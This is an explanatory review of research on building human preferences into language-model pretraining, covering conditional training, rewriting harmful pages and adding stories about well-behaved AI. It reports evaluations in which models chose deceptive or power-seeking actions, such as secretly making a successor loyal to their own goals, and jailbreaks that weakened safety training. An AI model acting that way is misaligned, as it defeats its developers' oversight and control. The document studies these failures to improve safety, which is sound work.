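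Removing the bad text beforehand has costs of its own, as Welbl and colleagues found with toxicity filters in 2021. Korbak and colleagues therefore kept it and labeled it. They tried to reduce three kinds of unwanted text, each of which a program could score:

- **Toxic language**, scored by a classifier trained on online comments.
- **Personal information**, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers.
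- **Badly formatted Python code**, meaning code that breaks the rules of PEP8, a widely used style guide.

The scores stood in for human preferences. Despite the paper's title, nobody compared a model's outputs for this project. For code, the scores measured only style, not whether a program worked.

The models had the design of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and each trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The most successful method, conditional training, has four steps:

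1. Split every document into sentences, or into lines if it is code, and score each one.
2. Put a marker meaning "good" before each sentence that meets a cutoff, and a marker meaning "bad" before the others.
3. Pretrain the model in the usual way to predict the next token, markers included.
4. To generate text, start with the "good" marker and set the probability of the "bad" one to zero.

The loss is the same as in ordinary pretraining, but the model learns two sets of probabilities, one for text marked good and one for text marked bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the sentences that follow a certain opening are marked bad, and that 60% of the bad sentences and 1% of the good ones contain an insult. An ordinary model would learn to write an insult about 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01). A model trained with markers learns the two rates separately, so after a "good"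 marker it would write an insult about 1% of the time.

CTRL had used markers for whole documents, but Korbak and colleagues found that marking single sentences worked much better. Askell and colleagues had also used "good" and "bad" labels in PMP, but only to train a reward model.

WebText's filter used human judgment differently, by discarding pages whose links had too few Reddit votes. A model trained only on the accepted pages can't learn how they differ from the rejected ones. It also learns from bad sentences on the accepted pages in the same way as from good ones.

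### How the other methods compared

Korbak and colleagues tested four alternatives to conditional training:

| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Discard documents with a low average score and repeat the rest |
| Unlikelihood training | Lower the probability of each token in a low-scoring sentence |
| Reward-weighted regression | Give low-scoring sentences less weight in the loss |
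| Advantage-weighted regression | Give less weight to text that scores worse than a running estimate predicted |

The last two methods come from reinforcement learning, and neither reduced unwanted text much, perhaps partly because of the settings used. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's weight in training by exp(R/β), where R is its score. For toxicity, R ranged from −1 for certainly toxic to 0 for certainly harmless, and β was 1. Even the most toxic sentence kept exp(−1), or 37%, of its normal weight, so the model still learned to imitate it.

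Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of the model's text by 92%, from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the score was still falling when training ended. As a rough measure of lost ability, the researchers also checked how much each model's predictions differed from those of GPT-3, or of Codex for code. No other method beat conditional training on both measures in any of the three tasks. Filtering produced the best-formatted code, but on two of the three tasks its predictions differed the most from those of GPT-3 or Codex.

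Results on tests of particular skills were mixed. The conditional models did slightly better than ordinary ones on LAMBADA and about as well on a set of language tasks after fine-tuning, but worse on programming problems. Only the filtered model matched the ordinary one on programming, and only when each model had 100 attempts at a problem.

The researchers then had an InstructGPT model write prompts designed to provoke bad output, building on the most successful ones over ten rounds. For toxicity and personal information, conditional training kept the scores as much as ten times lower than ordinary pretraining. But the scores were still rising after the tenth round, so more rounds would have provoked worse output.

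### Adding feedback only at the end

To test whether it was better to start early, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that had finished 50% or 90% of their pretraining and used feedback for the rest. Starting earlier always gave better scores. For personal information, the model trained with markers throughout produced about 13 items per 10,000 characters. The model that began halfway produced 18, and the one that began at 90% produced 23. (The paper calls the full treatment two to three times as effective as the latest start, but these figures give a ratio of about 1.8.)

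The models that started late also saw much less feedback, so the comparison can't separate the effect of getting feedback earlier from the effect of getting more of it. The comparison is still realistic because, as the researchers pointed out, even 10% of training is far more than developers usually spend on fine-tuning.

It also provides little evidence about RLHF. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it gave them worse results than supervised fine-tuning. Other groups had got good results from reinforcement learning by then, so a better-tuned version might have narrowed the gap. In his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) presented such methods as complementary to RLHF.

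Google tried markers on a larger model, PaLM 2, in 2023. Korbak and colleagues report that Google got good results on toxicity by marking only a fraction of the pretraining data, which suggests that developers may not need to score all of it.

### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, changed the text as well as labeling it. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and had a language model rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 to explain the danger or the history. One page offered a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, with little comment. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynchings were. The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those conversations into articles about why such requests are wrong.

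They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures and gave them the same kind of instruction and safety tuning. At that point nearly all the models refused harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on ordinary math problems, which can weaken safety training by accident, and measured how often they complied:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
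|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | 8.4% |

Training only on safe text made the model slightly less safe, perhaps because it had no examples of how to handle unsafe text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem before any fine-tuning. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe of those compared under ordinary generation.

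The warning tags in the last row resemble the "bad" marker in conditional training. Maini and colleagues inserted them at a random 5% or so of positions in harmful text. When the model generated an answer, a program kept several possible continuations and, at each step, dropped the half most likely to lead to a tag. The drop from 20.0% to 8.4% therefore depends on this search as well as on the pretraining. Adding the tags during pretraining still made a large difference, since about 30% of harmful requests succeeded when the researchers added them only during fine-tuning.

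### Stories about well-behaved AI

Web pages include many stories about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model asked to act as an AI assistant might predict that it should behave like those systems. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens.

They used 4,174 questions that put an AI in a difficult situation and offered two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. For each of 2,671 questions, language models wrote thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, in forms such as news articles, lectures and science fiction. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. The other questions had no matching documents.

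The table shows how often models chose the bad action before any post-training:

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. It also helped on questions without matching documents, so the models hadn't simply memorized answers. Extra stories about bad AI had a small effect on questions with matching documents and none on the others.

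All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When a prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on additional good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Even the model trained on extra stories about bad AI did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behavior early on may make it easier to train away later, which would complicate the argument that developers should never teach it.

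The comparison with post-training is weaker than it looks, because the safety data used in post-training mostly concerned misuse and toxic language, while the questions concerned deception and power-seeking. Post-training aimed at those problems might have done as well. The questions also measure only which of two written options a model favors, and a model could pick the better option but still behave badly when given a long task and tools.

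The models trained with good examples lost 2 to 4 percentage points on average across seven ability tests. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the training runs, so some of that loss may be due to chance.

### The cost of changing the rules

A developer who wants to change which requests a model refuses can repeat its post-training. For the largest InstructGPT model, post-training took less than 2% as much computing as pretraining. If the old policy is built into the pretraining data, changing it could mean repeating pretraining.

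Tice and colleagues answer that developers can add the new text near the end. They gave a finished base model another billion tokens, half of them about well-behaved AI. After post-training, the model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen such text throughout. If this result holds generally, developers could change the policy without retraining from scratch.

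In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues wrote a constitution, a document of principles for an assistant, and had a language model comment on web pages in the first person as an assistant that held those principles. The comments averaged 53 tokens and appeared in about 10% of documents. The researchers trained one model with the comments throughout pretraining and another with the same comments only in the final phase.

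Both models had 3 billion parameters and the same post-training. The early model followed the constitution better. On moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered, it chose the risky action about 19 percentage points less often. The late model did no better on those dilemmas than a model trained without the comments. It was at least as good as the early model at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

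These findings may be compatible. The documents that Tice and colleagues added late described AIs in situations close to those in the main test, whereas Minder and colleagues tested whether general principles carried over to new situations. Adding documents late might be enough to teach specific rules but not broader values. Nobody has tested that explanation with the same data and questions.

Sam and colleagues tested when to add the rewritten pages and refusals from *Safety Pretraining* during a 600-billion-token run. With ordinary generation, models were often safest when the new data was added after 20% or 60% of pretraining rather than at the start. With the search that avoids warning tags, adding it from the start generally worked best. Models that started later saw less safety data overall, but safety didn't rise steadily with the amount, so the timing itself probably mattered.

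### The human labels behind the scores

Pretraining on preferences still requires someone to decide which text is good. A developer needs a reward model or classifier before training starts, and that usually depends on human labels. Korbak and colleagues argue that scoring the text takes little compute, because the reward model can be much smaller than the model being trained and can run at low numerical precision. Their argument doesn't address where the standard for good text comes from.

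Much of the standard for personal information and code style came from written rules, but toxicity needed a trained classifier. Xu and colleagues had shown in 2021 that such classifiers can mistake a minority dialect for abuse. Maini and colleagues trained their safety classifier on 10,000 examples labeled by GPT-4, whose training had included RLHF. Minder and colleagues replaced labels with a written constitution, but they also relied on human reviewers and an already trained language model to produce good comments.

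The later methods therefore reuse human judgments at an earlier stage of training. They may need fewer new judgments, but they would also spread any mistakes in the old ones through far more training text.

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Apart from Google's work on PaLM 2, none of these pretraining experiments used a model larger than 6.9 billion parameters, a small fraction of GPT-3's size. Results from Minder and colleagues give some reason to expect the effects to persist in larger models. The advantage of an early start on moral dilemmas grew from about 4 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 19 in the larger one. But the larger model also trained on five times as much text, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered. Two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, and the researchers say the result at the scale of leading models is an open question.

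Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap. Tice and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and Minder and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, but developers now train leading models with a great deal of reinforcement learning. The o3 results show how much such training can change what a model responds to. Even fine-tuning on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values that Minder and colleagues had trained into their models, although the models that had started learning those values early still did better than the others. On one jailbreak test, the attacks' success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought it back to 2%, so some later safety training still seems necessary.

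The language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that most safety-related properties of its Gemini models seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The team was surprised and warned against assuming the same of other models. The finding is mildly encouraging for work on earlier stages, but it doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning.

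### What developers have disclosed

Companies say little about how they use preferences in pretraining. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists "conditional pre-training" among the model's safety measures, along with dataset filtering, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback. The name suggests a method like the markers in PaLM 2, but the card doesn't explain the method or report its results.

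Other disclosures describe only filtering at this stage. Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from its pretraining data, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). After pretraining, they trained two copies of the model separately. One went through large-scale reinforcement learning, and the other went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for safety, which taught it the principles it should follow. They then trained the final model to combine the first copy's abilities with the second copy's behavior.
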